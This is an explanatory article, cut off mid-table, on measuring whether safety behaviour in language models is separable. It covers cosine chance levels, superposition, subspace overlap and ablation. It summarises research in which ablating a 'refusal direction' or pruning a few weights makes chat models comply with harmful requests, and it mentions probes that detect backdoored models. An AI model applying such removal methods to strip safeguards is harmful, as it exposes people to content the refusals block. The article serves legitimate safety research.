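# Geometric measures of whether learned safety behaviour is separable: cosine similarity, subspace angles, CKA and ablation cost

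## What it means for safety behaviour to be separable

Large language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages that usually follow: instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions, and safety fine-tuning, which teaches it to favour responses that people consider acceptable. The most visible product of safety fine-tuning is refusal. For example, a chat model will usually decline a request for a plan to commit fraud.

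Separability is how well someone can tell a model's safety behaviour apart from its other abilities, or change that behaviour without disturbing them. Researchers disagree about how separable safety behaviour is, partly because "separable" covers at least three different properties of a network, and a network can have one without the others.

### Activations, directions and probes

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each input. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything written to it so far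 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Each such list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions or, equivalently, an arrow from the origin to that point.

The difference-in-means direction for harmfulness is easier to picture in a toy model whose residual stream has three dimensions instead of 4,096. If the model's activations average (4, 5, 2) over a batch of harmful requests and (1, 1, 2) over a batch of harmless ones, subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, and dividing by that length gives a vector of length one, (0.6, 0.8, 0).

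The dot product scores an activation along this direction by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The harmless average scores 1.4 and the harmful average 6.4. A new request with the activation (5, 5, 2) scores 7, so it looks harmful. Adding a cut-off at 3.9, halfway between the two averages, makes this a linear probe, which sorts inputs into two classes by comparing a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. More often, a learning algorithm picks the weights from labelled examples, but the probe works the same way.

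The same arrow can also be used to intervene. Subtracting 7 times (0.6, 0.8, 0) from (5, 5, 2) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), which scores exactly zero. The third number is unchanged, so later layers can still use anything they read from it alone. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) write this operation, called directional ablation, as x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where x is the activation and r̂ is the direction at length one. When *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applied it at every layer and every token, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. Because of these two effects, it is called the "refusal direction".

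Some properties may need more than one direction to represent them. In the toy space, all the points whose third number is zero form a plane through the origin. This plane is an example of a subspace, which is a flat set through the origin that can have any number of dimensions. Two directions are orthogonal (at right angles) when their dot product is zero. For example, the third axis is orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8, 0).

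All of this depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a feature, such as "this request is harmful", as a direction. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only one that does, or may capture only part of how the model represents refusal.

### What safety training changes

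Safety training seems to change models rather little. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) summarises several earlier studies as showing subtle, targeted changes to the weights and no large-scale rewiring. Jain and colleagues studied the mechanism in small models they trained on an artificial language, and checked their findings on Llama chat models where they could. Safety fine-tuning slightly altered the weights of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. The altered weights sent harmful inputs towards their null space, the set of activations that the weight matrix maps to zero. Harmful and harmless inputs ended up in separate clusters.

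Models learn much of what they need to recognise harm during pretraining. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes fitted to detect harmful requests in base models, which have only been pretrained, were about as accurate on the chat-tuned and distilled versions of those models. This was true across four model families, even though the later training had rotated the probed direction by up to 35 degrees.

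Refusal itself seems to develop later than the ability to recognise harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed the open model OLMo-3 through its published checkpoints. A three-dimensional subspace for moral content had settled almost completely by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it once, by about 40 degrees, and it stayed there. But the finished model's refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal. That is about twice the level expected by chance, so the precursor was weak. A case study in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused a request about explosives when the base model's refusal direction was ablated, but stopped refusing when its own was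 ablated. One prompt is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with a model that could already recognise harm and then learned to act on it.

### Three senses of separability

Safety behaviour is separable in the representational sense if the model encodes safety-related information in a distinct direction or subspace, from which an observer can tell whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse.

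The causal sense is stricter because it requires an intervention to change the safety behaviour without changing other abilities. Wollschläger and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a refusal direction. Ablating the direction should make the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse, while it still behaves normally on harmless prompts.

In the weight sense, safety behaviour is separable if some part of the weight change from alignment affects only safety behaviour. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) test whether such a part exists in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, starting by subtracting the base model's weights from those of the aligned model. If it does, a developer could isolate that part and shield it from later training.

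These senses of separability are distinct, though the theory gives some reason to connect them. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) sets out a version of the linear representation hypothesis which assumes that concepts that do not logically interfere allow independent interventions and are orthogonal under a suitable way of measuring angles. The ordinary dot product is not guaranteed to be suitable, and small cases show how behaviour can be separable in one sense but not another.

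Suppose the toy model's first number perfectly signals harm, but no later layer uses it. Refusal depends on the second number, which also signals to later layers that the text is an instruction. A probe on the first number will detect harm perfectly, yet erasing that number changes nothing, and altering the second disturbs both refusal and instruction-following. Safety behaviour is then separable in the representational sense but not in the causal sense. Real models have the same problem. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) fitted a probe to each of the 1,024 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in a Llama 2 chat model. More than half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of general accuracy, removing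 the best-scoring heads disabled refusal less effectively than removing weights that mattered for safety and not for other tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

The reverse is possible too. Let harmful requests land on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones on (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the difference in means vanishes, and no straight line puts the two harmful points on one side. A later layer can still multiply the two numbers and trigger a refusal whenever the product is positive. Cut that one connection and refusals stop, with nothing else affected. The behaviour is causally separable although no direction at the earlier layer reveals it. (A probe further on, where the product exists as a number, would find it, so a verdict of "not readable" can depend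 on the layer.)

Safety behaviour can be separable in the weights without being separable in the other senses. If a developer puts all of safety training into a small add-on module and keeps the rest of the network frozen, the safety update is easy to isolate and protect because it is stored in its own file. But if the module works by damping the signal that the model uses for all of chemistry, switching it on or off changes chemistry answers as well as refusals, and the model need not have a direction specific to harm.

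Causal separability also doesn't imply separability in the weight sense. Wei and colleagues removed safety behaviour fairly cleanly. Removing under 3% of their model's weights made it comply with nearly all harmful requests, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. They then froze the weights that mattered most for safety while fine-tuning the model on harmless examples, a process that tends to erode refusal. With about two-thirds of the weights frozen and 50 training examples, harmful requests still succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 91% when nothing was frozen. The training may have created new routes around the old mechanism.

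Work on other kinds of behaviour suggests similar caution. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) measured which layers mattered causally when a model recalled a fact. After accounting for the choice of layer, these measurements explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance in how well edits to the weights worked. In a controlled experiment on unlearning (training a model to forget something), *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) found that correctly identifying where the planted information was stored in the parameters did not predict the better place to intervene.

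### One-way dependence

A model relies on its general capabilities to behave safely. Wei and colleagues give the example of a request for five steps to commit fraud. The model has to understand that the request is for a procedure, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and then compose a suitable refusal. Jain and colleagues compare "design a bomb", "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs". Only the first is unsafe, and neither "design" nor "bomb" is enough on its own to show that a request is unsafe.

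Safety behaviour therefore depends on capability, but not the reverse. A base model can write code and summarise articles without any refusal training. The test result therefore depends on which of the two is damaged. Removing the final step, from recognising harm to refusing, may well leave comprehension intact, whereas damaging comprehension removes refusal as well.

Experiments have shown both halves. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3, the refusal rate on the test prompts fell from 0.25 to zero, while the score for moral judgement barely moved (0.73 against 0.75). The starting rate of 0.25 leaves limited room for an effect, but the asymmetry is expected. Wei and colleagues instead removed the weights that scored highest for safety, including those that ordinary tasks also use. Refusal disappeared, and average accuracy dropped from 0.58 to about 0.35. Many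 of the weights that matter most for refusing are evidently also needed to produce sensible text at all.

Refusal can therefore be removed with little loss of capability even when safety and capability overlap heavily. The removal may have disabled only the last step of a computation whose earlier steps also support capability.

### Three criteria for a safety region

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, offer a useful yardstick. Their subject is "safety regions", sets of parameters that supposedly govern safety behaviour, and they ask three things of any candidate:

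- **Reliability:** constraining or modifying the region changes how the model responds to safety-related questions.
- **Locality:** constraining it leaves other abilities alone.
- **Convergent identifiability:** different safety datasets, even ones about different kinds of harm, lead to the same region.

Reliability and locality together amount to the causal sense of separability, applied to parameters. Researchers tend to skip the third criterion. Li and colleagues note that most earlier work had checked the first two to some extent. When they tested four methods, they found that the identified regions changed with the dataset.

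The criteria also apply fairly easily to directions. If a model has a single refusal direction, the direction computed from prompts about drugs should resemble the one computed from prompts about cybercrime. Failing this criterion weakens the claim that a region or direction is a fixed part of the model. The region or direction may still be useful, and Li and colleagues say they do not deny that existing methods work in particular settings.

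### Why the answer matters

Separability in the representational sense can be enough for monitoring. A company that wants to detect dangerous requests needs a reliable signal, whether or not the model itself uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a simple difference-in-means detector that identified the triggered behaviour of deliberately backdoored models almost perfectly. Detection is harder on ordinary traffic. The harm probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful, so a direction that is easy to read may still mix harm with harmful-sounding vocabulary. A threshold set on one dataset also did not carry over to another.

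Separability in the weights matters for protecting safety during later training. Companies routinely fine-tune models for their own purposes, and Ponkshe and colleagues point out that even benign fine-tuning can degrade safety. If safety had its own subspace in the weights, a developer could filter each update to keep the new skill and remove the changes that damage safety. The simplest version of this idea is to freeze the safety regions, but reports on whether this works conflict. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing preserved safety and one, by Wei and colleagues, in which it failed.

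Separability in the causal sense also makes safety easier to lose, because anyone with access to the weights can remove a behaviour as cleanly as a developer can adjust it. Wei and colleagues suggest that making safety-critical regions hard to isolate could lead to inherently safer models.

Researchers use four measures to study these questions. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. Principal angles extend the comparison to subspaces. They are the successive smallest angles between two subspaces, and researchers often combine them into one overlap score from 0 to 1. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Ablation cost is the drop in performance on unrelated tasks when someone removes whatever produces the target behaviour,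 and it is the only one of the four that requires changing the network.

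## What a cosine can show in thousands of dimensions

Whether a cosine counts as large depends on the number of dimensions. In the three-dimensional toy space from the previous section, the cosine between two random directions is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so a cosine of 0.1 is not evidence that two directions are related. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost never have a cosine that large.

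### The chance level

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. To derive this, we can rotate the whole space until one direction lies along the first axis. Rotation doesn't change the angle, so the cosine is now the first entry of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. Each entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is the square root of 1/d.

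Larger cosines quickly become rare. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use a standard inequality to show that two vectors of random signs in d dimensions have a cosine beyond ±μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). In 4,096 dimensions, this bound is about 1% for a cosine of 0.05 and less than three in a billion for 0.1.

Unrelated directions are therefore nearly orthogonal by default. A cosine of 0.02 between a refusal direction and a direction for arithmetic is what two unrelated directions would give, so it is no evidence that training kept refusal apart from arithmetic. A cosine of 0.1 is good evidence that two directions are related, even though the angle between them is 84 degrees, nearly a right angle. The relation is weak, though, because the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other is the squared cosine, which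 is only 1%.

The 1/√d figure assumes that random directions spread evenly over all the dimensions, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. A better estimate replaces d with an effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal axes. If that number is 100, chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a measured cosine of 0.1 is unremarkable. Searching for the best match also raises the cosine expected by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 65,536 random directions to a given direction would have a cosine of roughly 0.07 with it. A cosine therefore needs a baseline made for the specific comparison. Reblitz-Richardson's cosine of 0.155 was about twice the chance level, but would have appeared to be ten times the chance level if 1/√d had been the baseline.

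Comparing raw activations is riskier still, because they usually share a large common offset. If the squared length of the offset is ten times that of the part that varies between inputs, two unrelated inputs have a cosine of 10/11, or about 0.91. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that subtracting the average activation first removes this effect. A difference in means also removes it, because the offset is in both averages.

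### Superposition and interference

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) builds on the fact that the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, the inequality above guarantees a set of about 28,000 directions in which every pair has a cosine within ±0.1. If the limit is ±0.15, it guarantees about ten billion.

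In superposition, a network uses this room to store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon, where neighbouring features have a cosine of 0.31.

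Features whose directions are not exactly orthogonal interfere with one another. Suppose a later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. Every other active feature then adds its own strength times its cosine with that direction. A single overlap of 0.016 hardly matters. With k other features active at strength one, some overlaps raise the reading and others lower it, so they add like the steps of a random walk and the total is typically about √(k/d) in size. For k = 100 and d = 4,096, this is 10/64, or about 0.16. An absent feature will therefore often read as about 0.16 or −0.16 instead of 0, while one that is present should read as 1.

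A network can tolerate that. Elhage and colleagues note that rare features seldom coincide and that a non-linear activation function can filter out small amounts of noise. But the random-walk estimate describes the typical input. If all 100 overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to about 1.6 and drown out the real signal. To rule this out, Garg and colleagues require every overlap to be smaller than ε/k, where ε is the tolerated error. They prove that storing m features this way takes on the order of k² log m dimensions, and that no linear readout can do much better. With non-linear decoding, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Either way, a model can store a very large number of features if few are active together.

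### How far interference spreads

Overlap between features makes it harder to change a feature as well as to read one, because pushing the activation along one feature's direction also shifts the reading of every feature that overlaps with it. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) derives a limit on this interference.

They compare two versions of a model's output after someone raises a single feature by an amount δ. In the ideal version, the output depends directly on the list Z of N feature values. In the realistic one, the model packs Z into a smaller space as a sum of unit-length feature directions and reads the values back with dot products. What it recovers is GZ, where G is the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of feature directions. If all the directions were orthogonal, G would be the identity matrix I and the two outputs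 would agree. Otherwise the expected squared difference between the outputs, averaged over which feature someone raises, is at most

½‖A‖² × [ E‖(G − I)Z‖² + δ²(N − 1)μ ]

Here A turns feature values into output scores, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The dictionary's coherence, μ, is the average squared cosine over all pairs of different features. The E‖(G − I)Z‖² term is the interference present before the intervention, and the δ² term is the interference the intervention adds. If K randomly chosen features are active at a time, with independent values of mean zero and variance σ², the limit simplifies to ½‖A‖²(N − 1)μ(Kσ² + δ²).

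The factor (N − 1)μ can be estimated for a real case. Miller and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model with 2,304 dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder, an add-on network that re-expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 65,536 features. If their directions were random, μ would be 1/2,304 and the factor would be about 28. A single neighbour with a cosine of 0.5 would contribute only 0.25 to the same sum, so thousands of overlaps that are negligible individually can together outweigh one large overlap. Packing the directions better would barely reduce the factor, because the Welch bound, a classical limit on how far apart many vectors can point, implies that no arrangement of 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions brings it below about 27.

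Researchers usually report the cosine between a safety direction and one or a few other directions. A near-zero cosine between the refusal and arithmetic directions means they have little direct overlap, but it doesn't show how much changing refusal would affect the rest of the model's behaviour.

The result is an upper limit, and it is loose in Miller and colleagues' numerical example. They also fine-tuned the autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping directions, adapted the language model around it, and then swapped features for men's first names while the model solved maths word problems. Over 3,960 trials, the new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strictest one, and accuracy on the maths did not change significantly. This supports the theory, but a character's name has no bearing on the arithmetic, so it was an easy test of whether other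 abilities survive. On another measure of interference, how much of the original wording survived the swap, the two milder penalties did worse than no penalty.

### Overlapping features that can be read apart

The calculations so far assume that a network reads a feature along the same direction it writes it, but the two directions can differ. Suppose a network writes one feature along a₁ = (1, 0) and another along a₂ = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8. A later layer can read the first feature with the probe b₁ = (1, −4/3). The dot product of b₁ with a₁ is 1 and with a₂ is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the second feature doesn't affect the reading. Similarly, the probe (0, 5/3) reads the second feature without interference from the first.

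Garg and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing large dictionaries in which almost all the writing directions point nearly the same way, yet a linear probe can recover every feature accurately. Accurate recovery depends on each feature's writing direction being nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' probes. A high cosine between two difference-in-means vectors therefore doesn't show that a model can't distinguish the two properties.

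However, both probes above have length 5/3, so they amplify any random noise in the activation by a factor of 1.67. If the two features had a cosine of 0.995, the factor would be ten. Garg and colleagues show that when all writing and probe vectors must have length close to one, each feature's writing and probe vectors point in nearly the same direction and different features are nearly orthogonal, as in the familiar picture. So in practice, a very high cosine does suggest that two features are hard to separate when there is noise.

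### Noise in the estimates

Nobody measures a model's directions exactly. Researchers estimate them from a limited number of prompts, and the errors pull cosines towards zero.

Noise alone can give two independent estimates of the same direction a low cosine. Suppose the true direction has length 1 and each estimate has an error of length s. In a high-dimensional space, the errors are nearly orthogonal to the true direction and to each other, so the dot product of the estimates is about 1 and each has a squared length of about 1 + s². Their expected cosine is therefore about 1/(1 + s²), which is 0.5 when the error is as long as the true direction (s = 1) and 0.2 when it is twice as long (s = 2).

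The size of s depends on the number of prompts and on how cleanly the two sets separate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) defines a signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two sets. With n independent prompts in each set, s² = 1/(n × ratio). If the ratio is 0.01, 100 prompts per set give s = 1 and a ceiling of 0.5, while 1,000 prompts per set raise the ceiling to 0.91.

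This ratio seems to matter. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in superposition, where they knew the true direction, and found that the ratio closely tracked the cosine between the estimated and true directions (a rank correlation of 0.91). It had almost no relation to how much the dictionary's directions overlapped. Across six instruction-tuned models and 38 datasets, seven of them on safety, the ratio also correlated at 0.76 with how strongly adding the direction shifted the model's answers. They point out that this is a correlation and that something else may drive both.

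A cosine between two estimated directions therefore has to be compared with a ceiling, the value expected if the true directions were identical. The simplest way to estimate the ceiling is to split each set of prompts in half at random, estimate the direction from each half, and take the cosine r of the two estimates. Halving the prompts doubles the noise variance, so the ceiling for the full set is higher than r, at 2r/(1 + r). For example, prompts about drugs and prompts about cybercrime, each with its own harmless comparison set, might yield refusal directions with a cosine of 0.6. If the split-half cosine is 0.43 for each topic, the ceiling is also 0.6, so the true directions could be identical even though the measured cosine suggests two partly different mechanisms. Dividing the measured cosine by the geometric mean of the two ceilings gives a corrected estimate, which here is 1.

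Without this check, small or messy datasets make behaviours look more separable than they are.

### The shared-baseline artefact

A different mistake pushes cosines up. Researchers often compute several directions by subtracting the same average activation for harmless prompts. Call the average activations for drug, cybercrime and harmless prompts a, b and c, and suppose all three are orthogonal and have length 1. The directions a − c and b − c have dot product a·b − a·c − b·c + c·c, which equals 1 because only the last term is nonzero. Each direction has length √2, so the cosine is 1/2, which comes entirely from the shared c.

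The three averages are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the two directions are the sides that meet at c, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5. The cosine rises if the harmless average lies further from the origin, reaching 0.8 when c is twice as long as a and b.

Sampling noise alone can produce the same cosine. If three equally large sets of prompts come from a single source and one set's average is subtracted from each of the other two averages, both resulting "directions" are pure noise. Their expected cosine is still about 0.5, because they share the noise from the subtracted set. In 4,096 dimensions, the simple chance formula would put that 32 standard deviations from zero.

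Unrelated harm categories would produce a cosine of roughly 0.5 when their directions are measured against a shared baseline. This weakens cosine similarity as a test of convergent identifiability, the requirement that different safety datasets lead to the same region or direction. Using separate halves of the harmless set removes the shared noise, but both directions still start from the same underlying harmless mean. A better design gives each topic its own matched baseline, such as harmless questions about medicines for the drug prompts and about networks for the cybercrime prompts.

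### The choice of inner product

These cosines use the ordinary dot product, which weights every axis equally, but training may not scale the axes in a way that justifies equal weights. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. If we triple the first coordinate of every vector and adjust the next layer's weights to divide it by three, the network still computes the same outputs, but the two vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8.

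Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the angles between vectors at the last step of a language model can change without changing the model's output probabilities. At that step the model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λᵀγ). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it can't favour one set of angles over another.

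Park and colleagues solve this by choosing an inner product based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. A causal inner product is one under which all such pairs are orthogonal. Park and colleagues also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept barely helps predict a separable one. These conditions leave one free number per dimension, and they simply set them all to 1. The resulting inner product is γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors. This is equivalent to rescaling the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction (whitening) and then taking the usual dot product.

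They tested this on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, clustered together. The inner product also helped with steering. After the words "Long live the", moving the model along the resulting gender direction made "queen" more likely than "king" without affecting capitalisation.

The orthogonality is weaker evidence than the steering. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Chance may explain this. Once whitening has given the word vectors equal variance in every direction, unrelated differences between words behave much like random directions, which are nearly orthogonal in thousands of dimensions. The clusters of related concepts are harder to explain by chance.

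Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a related problem in recommender systems. These models give every user and item a vector and predict a user's interest from the dot product. If the training penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, stretching any axis for the items and shrinking it correspondingly for the users changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. In one valid solution, the cosine between any two different items is zero. Another solution makes identical predictions but gives quite different similarities. When the penalty applies to each set separately, as weight decay does in deep networks, the solution is unique up to rotation, which doesn't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this solution gives the most meaningful similarities, and they expect the problem to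 be at least as bad in deep models.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training rather than the cosine. If training forces every item vector to have length one, the axes can't be stretched arbitrarily, because stretching one would break that constraint. The proof as written overlooks the possibility that stretching one axis and shrinking another could cancel out, but the conclusion holds when there are many varied items. Bouhsine agrees that normalising vectors *after* training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch is already in them, and lists deep networks among the cases where the original warning stands. Computing a cosine amounts to normalising after training, so the reply doesn't show that cosines are reliable in general.

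*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that this concern matters in practice. It compared cosines in the language model BERT with human judgements of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. For the most frequent words, people judged that 54% of the pairs matched, while a cosine threshold gave 25%. The vectors of common words spread over a larger region, which lowers their cosines regardless of meaning.

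### Directions inside a language model

Only part of this dispute applies to the directions that safety researchers study. Park and colleagues prove their result for the vectors at the model's output and say they don't address intermediate layers, where most refusal directions come from.

Most current transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer's computation, dividing the activation by its overall size. Stretching one axis would change that size by a different factor for each input, and no fixed adjustment to the weights could undo this. Rotating the stream changes neither the size nor the cosines. The cosine of two residual-stream directions is therefore a definite property of the model, unlike the cosines of Steck and colleagues' item vectors.

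The same doesn't hold inside an attention head. A head uses dot products between vectors called queries and keys to determine how much to draw on each token. Yao and colleagues show that transforming the queries and applying the opposite transformation to the keys can change the cosines between keys without changing the function the model computes. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to the cosines between their keys. It could discard different tokens under two parameter settings that compute the same function. A cosine between safety directions in query or key space can likewise change when the model's function doesn't.

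The cosine between two directions x and y in the residual stream is well defined, but it isn't always the relevant one. A later layer applies a weight matrix W to the stream, so the relevant angle for that layer is between Wx and Wy. W may stretch some axes far more than others, so x and y can be orthogonal in the stream and still affect each other in later layers.

A probe and a difference in means can both be good and still have a cosine well below 1. In the two-feature example above, the probe b₁ reads its feature perfectly, yet its cosine with that feature's own writing direction is 0.6. A researcher who treated the two vectors as estimates of the same direction would wrongly conclude that at least one was poor. Yao and colleagues note that the two are different kinds of object that happen to be lists of the same length, and that comparing them by cosine already assumes a particular inner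 product. Cosines also ignore length, which doesn't matter for ablation, since it uses only the direction, but does matter for steering, where the length of the added vector determines how far the activations move.

Yao and colleagues also consider the objection that the angles measured in a trained network are facts about that network, whatever other versions might exist. They agree, but reply that these facts are specific to that network and the training run that produced it. To attribute a cosine to safety training in general, researchers would have to show that it stays stable across random seeds and training runs.

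## What subspace angles and CKA compute

Cosine similarity compares two directions, but a safety behaviour may need several. For example, the moral content that Reblitz-Richardson followed through training occupied a three-dimensional subspace. Principal angles extend the cosine to subspaces of any size. CKA instead compares how two representations arrange the same prompts, without matching up their directions.

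### Principal angles

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions orthogonal to the pair already found, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. The angles are unique even when the directions that produce them are not (Aubrun, 2021, *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*).

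Computing them takes three steps:

1. Choose an orthonormal basis for each subspace, which is a set of unit vectors at right angles that together span it. Write the two bases as the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂.
2. Multiply them to get Q₁ᵀQ₂, a table of the cosines between every basis vector of one subspace and every basis vector of the other.
3. Find the singular values of this table, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its own natural axes. They are the cosines of the principal angles.

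In three dimensions, let the first subspace be the plane of the first two axes and the second be the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The table of dot products between their basis vectors has 1 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the singular values are 1 and 0.6 and the angles are 0 and 53 degrees. The planes share the first axis and are tilted 53 degrees from each other around it.

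The third step matters because a subspace has many possible bases. If we describe the second plane by the two unit vectors halfway between (1, 0, 0) and ±(0, 0.6, 0.8), the table's entries become 0.71, 0.71, 0.42 and −0.42. No single entry shows that the planes share an axis, but the singular values are still 1 and 0.6.

Subspace overlap is the average of the squared cosines, which here is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. Ponkshe and colleagues, who apply it to changes in a model's weights, write it as

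‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the table, and k₁ and k₂ are the dimensions of the two subspaces. The sum of the squared entries always equals the sum of the squared singular values, so the overlap can be computed without finding the angles.

Because the overlap score divides by the smaller dimension, a small subspace entirely inside a larger one scores 1. For example, a 10-dimensional safety subspace inside a 400-dimensional subspace used for general abilities scores 1, although 390 of the larger subspace's dimensions lie outside the safety subspace. A related score in the survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, divides by the larger dimension, which would give 0.025. The first score measures whether the safety subspace lies within the general one, and the second measures whether the two subspaces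 are the same.

### The overlap expected by chance

An overlap of 0.68 is close to chance for two planes in three dimensions, since random planes there have an average overlap of 2/3. In general, the chance level for subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ is the larger of the two divided by d, the dimension of the whole space. This is because each basis vector of the first subspace has squared length 1, and a random k₂-dimensional subspace captures k₂/d of that on average. The k₁ basis vectors together contribute k₁k₂/d, and dividing by the smaller of k₁ and k₂ leaves the larger one over d.

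Two random 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream therefore have an overlap of about 0.1. A single random direction and a random 400-dimensional subspace have the same expected overlap, because it depends on the dimension of the larger subspace and not the smaller. The cosine between that direction and its closest match in the subspace is typically about 0.31, which would be 20 standard deviations from zero for two random directions.

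The smallest angle is even easier to misread. Aubrun derives how the principal angles between large random subspaces are distributed. For two 400-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the angles range from about 54 to 90 degrees, so the best-matched pair of directions has a cosine of about 0.59 even though the subspaces are unrelated. If each subspace has half as many dimensions as the full space, the angles spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees. For smaller cases, *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) identifies the exact distribution of the squared cosines. A researcher who reports only the smallest angle should compare it with the smallest angle between random subspaces of the same sizes.

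### How many dimensions to keep

Activations and weight changes usually spread over many dimensions, so a researcher has to decide how many directions to include in a subspace. The usual method is to rank the directions by how much variation they explain and keep the top ones until their combined share reaches a threshold. Ponkshe and colleagues keep the smallest number of directions that retain a chosen fraction of the total squared size of a weight change. This number can differ between the two matrices being compared, and the larger number determines the chance level.

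The choice can change the result completely. Suppose two sets of activations in 4,096 dimensions have the same ten leading directions and are otherwise unrelated:

| Dimensions kept in each | Expected overlap | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

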